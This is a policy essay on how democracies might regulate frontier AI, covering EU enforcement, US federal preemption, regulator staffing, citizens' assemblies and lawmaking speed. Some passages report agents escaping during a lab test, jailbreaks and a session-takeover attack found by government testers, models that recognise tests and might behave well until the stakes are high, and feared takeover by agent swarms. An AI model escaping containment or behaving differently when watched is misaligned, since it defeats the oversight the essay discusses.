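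The EU has the strongest law but faces a similar problem. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and first used them later that month, when it asked leading developers about safety, security and outside testing, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

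On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If she is right, a stricter duty to report will reveal only part of the problem. The law also needs to require developers to keep logs of what their agents do, in a form that inspectors can search.

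The Commission may not have jurisdiction over the July breach. Several lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as a central question in the case. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts a court fight over this broad reading. The reading fits the Act's purpose, but a judge who kept to the Act's wording might well reject it. Legislators could settle this by extending the Act to models that developers use or test internally, since the most capable models spend months in internal use or testing before release.

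In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three European non-profits urge the EU to go beyond information requests and, where necessary, use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission is at least preparing for long investigations. Under draft rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, to a maximum of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026).

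### Washington against the states

Congress could override, or preempt, the American state laws with a single statute. The technology industry has wanted this for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws the administration considered too burdensome.

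The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It began as part of the June draft, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its authors had not split it up (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. The original version would also have barred states from adding their own duties in these areas.

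The midterm elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and take over in January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

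A federal floor would also need a rule for deciding which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would make that decision. If federal law required both audits and a report of any incident within three days, while a state required reports within one day but no audits, a court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state's deadline. Comparing them duty by duty would keep both the federal audits and the one-day deadline.

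At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI. States enacted 131 AI laws of all kinds in 2025. Schruers's complaint is reasonable when applied to conflicting rules on matters such as age checks, but it is much weaker against frontier laws, which only three states have and which closely resemble one another.

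Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that the bill's three-year freeze was too long, since "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The June draft was also weak because its audits and disclosure duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Automatic expiry makes sense for dangerous powers that a legislature gives to the government, but for safety duties it only rewards companies for delaying the renewal vote.

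The administration has weakened state laws without a federal statute. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broad AI law when the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on either suit.

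### Staff, money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $80 million a year and employed more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had over 125 people that year, but many of them were lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office promotes AI as well as regulating it. The June draft would have given the American testing centre $300 million over three years, ten times its present budget.

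The EU's AI Office has the weakest testing record of the three offices but the strongest legal rights. It can compel a developer to give it access to a model, while the British and American testers rely on invitations. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the American centre's agreements with developers are voluntary and cover unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that expects an embarrassing result could stop inviting the British or American testers.

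Government testers have found problems that developers missed. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question. The institute also found that safeguards were improving. Its experts took about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. The same year, the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were harmless, but the centre combined them into an attack that took over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day.

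These successes cost very little compared with what the companies spend. Regulators also need lawyers, and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" in earlier cases against technology companies. Higher salaries would help. So would charging frontier developers a fee to fund their supervision, as many countries do with banks. The law should set the fee, so that a developer cannot cut the budget of an inspector it dislikes.

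### What the companies spend on politics

AI companies and their investors put large sums into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million, mostly on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to a group that supports AI regulation. These sums total $210 million, which is 21 times the annual budget of the American testing centre.

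The industry's spending has not won it everything it wanted. It lost the Senate vote in 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026 although Schruers's group had asked him to veto it. Voters are also hard to persuade about AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

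Lobbyists probably have more influence over the details, which few voters follow. A few words in the definition of a critical safety incident, for example, can determine whether a developer has to report a break-in. Anthropic's donation does not remove this problem, since a company can favour regulation and still prefer rules that give it an advantage over its rivals. A legislature with few technical staff will find it hard to tell whether a company's proposed wording corrects a real error or creates a loophole.

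### Can regulators govern systems more capable than themselves?

Even a well-funded regulator may one day face AI systems that its staff cannot understand. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways and at a similar level. Legislators know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about their reasons and replace them.

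Rost points out that such checks normally fail separately. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee that can change its leaders. But if an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, all the checks can fail at once, because each depends on somebody being able to judge the system's work. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases, but that can rise to 20% if they all rely on the same team's understanding of the model.

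Rost mainly studies people who give a superintelligent system limited authority over them, and applies the argument only briefly to regulators of AI. A regulator that can still refuse permission is in a better position than those people. Rost also distinguishes systems whose reasoning is hidden from systems whose reasoning no human could follow. Law can do a lot about the first kind. In a 2016 case, for example, Wisconsin judges let courts use software that predicted reoffending even though its maker kept the method secret. The judges required a warning about the software's limits, but a legislature could have required the maker to disclose the method.

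A regulator can also check some things without understanding the model. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, but its electricity bills and chip purchases show that it ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of full speed, the chips would have performed about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the claimed maximum. Inspectors can also check whether a test computer is connected to the internet and whether the off switch works.

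Medicine regulators have long approved drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still argue about why it helps. Regulators require companies to prove in trials that a drug is safe and effective, and refuse the drug if the evidence is poor. Legislatures could likewise put the burden of proof on AI developers. But researchers have found that some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so a model, unlike a drug, could behave well because it is in a trial. Trials of AI would therefore need to continue after release, and even then a very capable model might behave well until the stakes were high.

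Regulators could also use AI to inspect AI. In 2023 OpenAI researchers used GPT-2, a small model, to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks GPT-4 did far better than GPT-2 but still fell short of its full ability. This is mildly encouraging, though the experiment did not involve deception by GPT-4. Rost thinks checks need independence, which a regulator would lose if it bought its inspecting model from the company it inspects. It would do better to use several models from different sources.

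### Giving legislators their own experts

Congress once had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office was cheap, at about $22 million a year towards the end, but some Republicans never forgave it for casting doubt in 1988 on Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. It lost its funding soon after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

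A revived office would have to work faster than the old one, which often took more than a year to finish a study. Developers can release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. The office could answer legislators' questions within weeks and keep longer studies for matters that change slowly, such as the use of AI in courts. It would also need staff with security clearance and a legal right to see developers' incident reports and test results. Without that access, it would have to rely on published material, most of which the companies write. Several years of guaranteed funding would make it harder for a new majority to close the office over one unwelcome report.

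Specialist committees could help legislators build their own knowledge. Democratic leaders have considered a select committee on AI in the House, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it because it would take work from them. A bipartisan group of House members has set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious malfunctions and brief Congress on them, though a caucus, unlike a committee, cannot compel anyone to testify.

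With a single committee, a bill would not have to go through eight. But lobbyists would have fewer people to win over, and the committee's members might grow close to the companies they deal with every week. Congress could limit this risk by rotating members, as the House does on its intelligence committee, and by having the committee share its evidence with the committees that handle defence, labour and consumer protection.

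Committees also need to get documents that companies don't want to hand over. American committees can issue subpoenas, but if a witness refuses to comply, a committee usually has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute or go to court, which can take years. A subpoena to an AI company that the president favours might therefore never be enforced.

British committees have had to improvise to get evidence from technology companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook. That November the committee learned that the head of an American software company, who had obtained internal Facebook emails in a lawsuit, was visiting London. Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel and brought him to Westminster, where officials warned him that he could face a fine or prison. He handed over the emails, and the committee published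 about 250 pages of them. But a committee can seldom count on someone who holds a company's secrets visiting London.

Germany's constitution gives this power to the opposition too. A quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and demand documents. This matters for AI because a governing majority may want to protect a company that supplies the army or funds the majority's campaigns. In the United States, the majority normally controls subpoenas, so the Democrats who promised investigations in November had to win an election before they could compel anyone to answer.

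## Should citizens or AI systems decide more?

In committees of inquiry, as in elections, most people watch while someone else asks the questions. In Eagleton's account, Runciman describes two ways to change how democracies make decisions. A state could give AI systems more political power, which would bring "better answers" but also "worse accountability" and "inhumanity". Or it could give the public a larger role, which would make decisions more accountable and humane but lead to worse answers.

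Eagleton thinks Runciman underrates the public. He points to Runciman's own example, the invasion of Iraq, which the public opposed because it did not believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The public was right about the weapons, but Runciman replies that crowds are not wise about questions like the wider consequences of British involvement. He may be right, but the governments that chose the war also misjudged its consequences.

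### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group the time and evidence that most voters lack. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire on AI, 177 offered to take part for four days. A lottery then picked 40 of them, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

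The weighting worked fairly well on education, reducing the share of graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the final group. But only one in forty of the people invited had volunteered, so it could not correct for everything, and those chosen were keen voters.

The members spent their first day learning about AI and agreeing rules for discussion. They then picked the issues that mattered most to them and drafted 20 proposals, without using AI. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for workers changing careers and labels for work made by humans. Their motto was "AI, good servant, bad master", and they wanted limits on how much AI systems may decide by themselves.

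Citizens' assemblies are usually weakest at the last step, the government's response. Two universities ran the Swiss assembly, so its members could only hope that politicians would listen. An EU panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after discussions that included AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the proposals would inform its work. That statement commits it to very little. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, as SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* notes, and again in its second, in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

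Governments have not listened to citizens much better in other formats. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI in three countries, including the United States and Australia, and found that none of the governments had truly responded to citizens' concerns. One American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that industry, officials and academics had more influence than unions or community groups on most American states' AI committees. Connecticut's committee, which held seven meetings and heard more than 20 speakers, recommended setting up a permanent committee.

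### Ireland's route from assembly to constitution

Several countries have held citizens' assemblies, and *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) mentions that Ireland has used them to consider changes to its constitution. The Irish constitution can only be amended by referendum, so voters have the final say on any constitutional change an assembly proposes.

In 2013 an Irish convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. The constitution also prohibited abortion almost entirely, and politicians had avoided the question for decades. A second assembly, of 99 citizens and a judge, spent five weekends on it. After hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee studied the result, and the government drafted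 an amendment. In May 2018 the amendment won 66% of the vote, close to the share in the assembly.

This route does not always succeed. In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments that stemmed from a later assembly on gender equality, one of them by 74% to 26%. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support it.

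The Irish sequence also improves on Runciman's picture of participation. Nobody can vote out 99 people chosen by lot, so an assembly alone is not very accountable, but a referendum lets everyone else reject its work. A country could use the same steps to ban machines from firing on its own citizens. But its government would still decide whether to hold the vote. The Irish government, for example, chose not to hold a referendum on the convention's recommendation to lower the voting age to 16.

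### Do citizens give worse answers?

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Good evidence can therefore make the majority much more likely to be right by raising each person's chance from 45% to 55%.

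Condorcet's result depends on people making their mistakes independently. Organisers choose an assembly's experts, and if every member relies on the same misleading one, they will all make the same mistake. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers this dependence on organisers the main weakness of citizens' assemblies, which have so far struggled to change the questions they are given. If a ministry asks an assembly how to speed up the use of AI in hospitals, the members may never discuss whether to use it.

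In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has picked the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

Digital tools could let many more people help set the agenda. In a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. Of these, 41 were chosen by lot to discuss the answers in three online sessions, and the organisers then took the group's ideas back to the borough. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that the members got on well, though several disliked the parts of the discussion when they could not see one another.

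A further step would be to let AI work out what a population would conclude if it deliberated. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* says this has some appeal because such a system would depend less on organisers. But nobody takes responsibility for the AI's conclusion in the way that members of an assembly take responsibility, as a group, for their proposals.

### When AI advises and when it decides

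There is good evidence that machines can answer some questions better than officials do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 42% fewer people with no rise in crime, or jail as many people as the judges did and reduce crime by up to a quarter. People still have to choose between these goals, because no amount of data can show which one a city should prefer.

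AI could also help with work that governments do slowly or not at all. Tennison (2026), who chairs a panel that advises the British government, gives examples in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* of how AI could reduce waiting times and help people who speak little English or need support outside office hours. She adds that public bodies find it hard to test what language models tell people, partly because they often lack records of questions that staff have answered well. A disclaimer that might be enough for a company may not be enough for a public service, because wrong advice about benefits could leave somebody unable to pay the rent.

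Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a decision and leaves citizens to find the mistakes. The scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had reported. The method was unlawful, and the government used it to demand about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Recipients had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government ended the scheme only after people sued, and a royal commission later established who had known what.

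Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. A parliament can question a human minister and remove one who has lied, but removing Diella would punish nobody. That December, prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. They have yet to prove it in court, but the case illustrates why a machine that takes no bribes is not enough to end corruption. Somebody still writes its instructions and chooses its data, and that person is harder to identify than a minister.

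Runciman is right that machine decisions threaten accountability, but governments can avoid much of the trade-off by using AI for advice. A judge who rejects an algorithm's prediction can explain why, and an appeal court can review the reasons. This works only while judges have the time and confidence to reject predictions.

### Lepore and Allen on democracy and machines

The historian Jill Lepore thinks machines have already taken over too much of politics. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she describes a "government without consent, even government without humans". By "artificial state" she means the digital systems, mostly in private hands, that campaigns and companies use to sort voters, test messages on them and steer public debate. Her idea is different from Hobbes's artificial man.

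Lepore starts the story in the late 1950s, when campaigns began to use computers to analyse voters. She told Harvard FAS that using the best tools to run a campaign "is not a terrible idea", but she fears that politicians will stop talking to constituents and extract data about them instead. A politician who relies only on that data may never hear an opinion it has no category for.

Lepore argues that people can dismantle the artificial state because they built it, just as they dismantled feudalism and slavery. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because many voters like the services that collect their data. Enslaved people and their allies could name the slaveholders and the laws that protected slavery, and they still needed a war to end it in the United States.

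Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, is more hopeful about technology. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen*, she argues that AI poses a constitutional problem because political institutions are themselves technologies. People invented electoral districts and voting methods to carry citizens' views into decisions, so a machine that changes how information moves can break them. She and the economist E. Glen Weyl describe two dangers. In "collapse", fakes and false identities leave voters with no information they can rely on. In "singularity", a term they use differently from Runciman, a few people gain enough money, data and surveillance power to escape democratic control.

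Allen wants a bill of rights against the powers of AI, which would spell out what old rights, such as freedom from searches without a warrant, require when cameras can follow everyone. But she thinks Americans must first reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights. She says regulations for technology companies are easy enough to devise, but the people now in power are "in bed with tech companies". The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws suggests she overstates this a little, though she is probably right about the finer details of legislation, which few voters watch.

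She would judge any new tool by whether it strengthens human judgement or replaces it. For example, she likes Polis, software that lets people comment on an issue in their own words and shows where groups with different views agree. The test is sensible but, as she admits, hard to apply. A summary of a bill helps legislators who would otherwise have read nothing, but harms those who would have read the bill itself.

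### Letting the public write an AI model's principles

Developers already write something like constitutions for their models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers to fit a written list of principles and trains on the revised versions. In a further round of training, an AI system rewards the answers that better fit the same principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, welcomes the method's openness but objects that a company has made political choices on everyone's behalf. Publishing the principles also does little to explain any particular answer.

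Abiri would have the public write the principles for every frontier model used in a country. After a campaign to teach people about AI, anyone could propose ideas at hearings or online. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the principles in private, so that they could bargain freely. Voters or an elected body would approve or reject the draft.

New "AI courts" would decide what the principles mean in practice. If a lending system turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, a court could rule that the system had broken a principle of fairness. Developers would train later models on such rulings, since constantly retraining existing ones would cost too much. The state could fine developers who ignored the constitution, or protect those who followed it from some lawsuits.

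Abiri calls this a thought experiment and assumes that the training works. He leaves open whether the First Amendment would allow it, and what a small country could do if developers refused to make a special model for it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested part of the idea in a small trial. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. The public's list and Anthropic's overlapped by about half, and a model trained on the public's list was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias.

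The greater danger is capture. A government that controlled the drafting could influence how every model in the country discussed that government. Drafting by competing companies is less democratic, but nobody can gain control of all of them by winning one vote.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard for publicly owned models, with Denmark as its example. Where a disagreement survives informed debate and divides social groups, the constitution would print the minority's version beside the majority's, so anyone could see if the same group kept losing. In the paper's simulations, the process stayed stable even when half of all citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. A committee of 20 drawn by lot from such a population would have only about a 2% chance of meeting that condition.

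*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a plan that would need fewer new institutions. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Only models trained on one of the three could win federal contracts. Developers could refuse, but few would want to lose the government as a customer. The American testing centre would check the submissions and train the council, so its independence would matter even more than it does now.

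### Whom people trust with AI

All of these schemes need an organiser that people trust. Before the Swiss assembly, the EPFL AI Center surveyed 734 people on how much they trusted various organisations "to develop and use AI responsibly". Of these, 57% had high trust in universities, 42% in the Swiss authorities, 10% in technology companies and barely 2% in social media companies. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 6% chose the companies and 27% did not know. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the results may be biased towards universities because a university ran the survey.

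In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures predate the second Trump administration and the breaches of 2026. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans called it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, and a survey in which they trusted independent experts over both the government and industry. It does not give the samples or the wording. People can want the state to act while doubting that it will act well, which is a reason to reform it.

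### What voters learn at work

Voters also have to be able to tell whether a government has done well. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models how their jobs affect this ability. At a port, a customs specialist knows inspections and a crane operator knows unloading, while a coordinator has to know how the two fit together with the railway, so the coordinator is better placed to judge a plan to expand the port. In the model, politicians work harder on policies that voters understand better. But employers pay for knowledge that raises output and ignore how it helps people vote, so workers can become too specialised for democracy to work well.

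AI can make this better or worse, depending on whose work it takes over. Suppose 80 specialists score 20 out of 100 on questions about complex policies, and 20 coordinators score 60. AI then does the work of ten people, who find jobs in the same proportions as the remaining work:

| | Specialists | Coordinators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 20 | 28 |
| AI replaces specialist work | 78 | 22 | 29 |
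| AI replaces coordination | 89 | 11 | 24 |

Output rises by 11% either way, so an employer has no reason to prefer one over the other. If replacing coordinators saved slightly more labour, employers would replace them, even when the damage to voters' understanding outweighed the gain.

Bonomi's evidence for the link between work and political knowledge is suggestive. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions on family policy more accurately when the questions matched what they knew from their jobs. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic duties knew more about inflation and the bank's mandate. Neither survey shows that the job caused the knowledge or tests whether politicians respond to it. In the model, Bonomi also assumes that every worker AI replaces finds other work.

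The best-informed people should not necessarily have more votes. In Bonomi's model, giving them extra votes improves policies that benefit everyone equally, but politicians also steer more public money to the groups with those votes. These groups may even keep what they know to themselves, because better-informed rivals would compete for the same money. Teaching specialists about matters outside their jobs can work better, even though it lowers output somewhat. Citizens' assemblies teach their members this way, but an assembly of 40 can do little to raise the average understanding of millions of voters.

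## Can reform come soon enough?

Ireland took two years to get from the convention that backed same-sex marriage to the referendum that approved it, which is quick for a constitutional change, but AI advances faster. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can spend several years on a single law. Reform may therefore come too late to matter, even if its advocates are right about what the state needs.

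### How long laws and amendments take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, in November 2022. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them while negotiating the rest. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

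The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will take longer still. They should have started on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to start work, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Negotiators failed to reach a deal on 29 April 2026 but reached one on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in other products.

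American states have been quicker. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, though it was the milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their timing uncertain, since different parties will control Congress and the White House.

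Amending the American constitution requires the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. In 1971 the states ratified the 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in 100 days. The 27th, which delays any change in congressional pay until after an election, took 202 years, but every other successful amendment took less than four. The 100 days understate how long the change to the voting age took, because members of Congress had been proposing it since 1942. The states also had a reason to ratify quickly, since a Supreme Court ruling in 1970 had left many of them facing the expense of separate voter rolls for state and federal elections. Other countries can amend their constitutions more easily. Chile's amendment on brain data took about a year.

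### Ten doublings

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. If they double every *d* months and a law takes *T* months to arrive, they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in that time. The table also shows the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months.

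| Process | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifying the 26th Amendment | 100 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| SB 53, introduction to force | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| AI Act, proposal to force | 40 months | 1,000 times | 50 times |
| AI Act, proposal to last high-risk duties | 87 months | 3.5 million times | 5,500 times |

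At the faster pace, if AI models could handle two-hour tasks when the Commission proposed a law, their successors would be able to handle tasks that take a working year by the time the law entered into force. The postponement of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 is alone long enough for four doublings.

The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the method. Nobody has good grounds for extending the trend over seven years, and METR cannot even tell whether it still holds, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score, and the 50% success rate used to measure the trend would be too low for most jobs. Being able to work a thousand times longer also doesn't make a model a thousand times more dangerous.

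The comparison also assumes that all laws go out of date at the same rate. A duty to report an escaped agent within 72 hours is as useful when agents can work for a year as when they can work for an hour, but a threshold of 10^26 operations goes out of date much sooner. Doublings matter most for rules that depend on what models can do, though even a rule that stays useful can be passed too late to prevent an accident.

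*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, casts doubt on whether AI could speed up lawmaking as well. It argues that if technology sped up tenfold and people did not, it would be much as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but institutions would still follow their own schedules. During the pandemic, for example, the American medicines regulator had to give 15 days' notice of a meeting on a vaccine. A model could draft an amendment to the AI Act in minutes, but EU governments would still have to agree to it.

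### Which forecast to plan for

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Congress began work on a statute in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target. At the AI Act's speed, it would take effect in May 2030. The elections that matter most for this target have already happened, since Trump and the representatives who won in November will serve until January 2029.

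The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which would leave legislators far more time. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The panel's definition is also demanding, since an AI system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's target is a goal for a single occupation, so both dates could be right. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

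Forecasts have moved in different directions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in February 2025 the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. By July 2026 that forecast had moved back to October 2032. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was forecasting one kind of harm, not the arrival of general AI, but if he is right, few laws that have not yet passed could take effect in time to help.

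Legislators can decide whether to act now without settling on one forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives before 2030, *L* the loss if there are no rules by then, and *c* the harm done by rules that turn out to be premature. Acting now is better when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *c*, acting now is better when *p* is above 10%, and someone whose median forecast is 2050 could easily believe it is that high. The argument is weaker if early rules are hard to repair, because *c* is then much larger.

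### Rules written too early

Amodei says he supported only disclosure rules in 2025 because he feared that stricter ones would miss the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic met this problem in its own scaling policy. He writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little and overlook some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, but a legislature has to pass another law. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, similarly warns that many American bills treat AI as static and may define it in ways that fail to cover future models.

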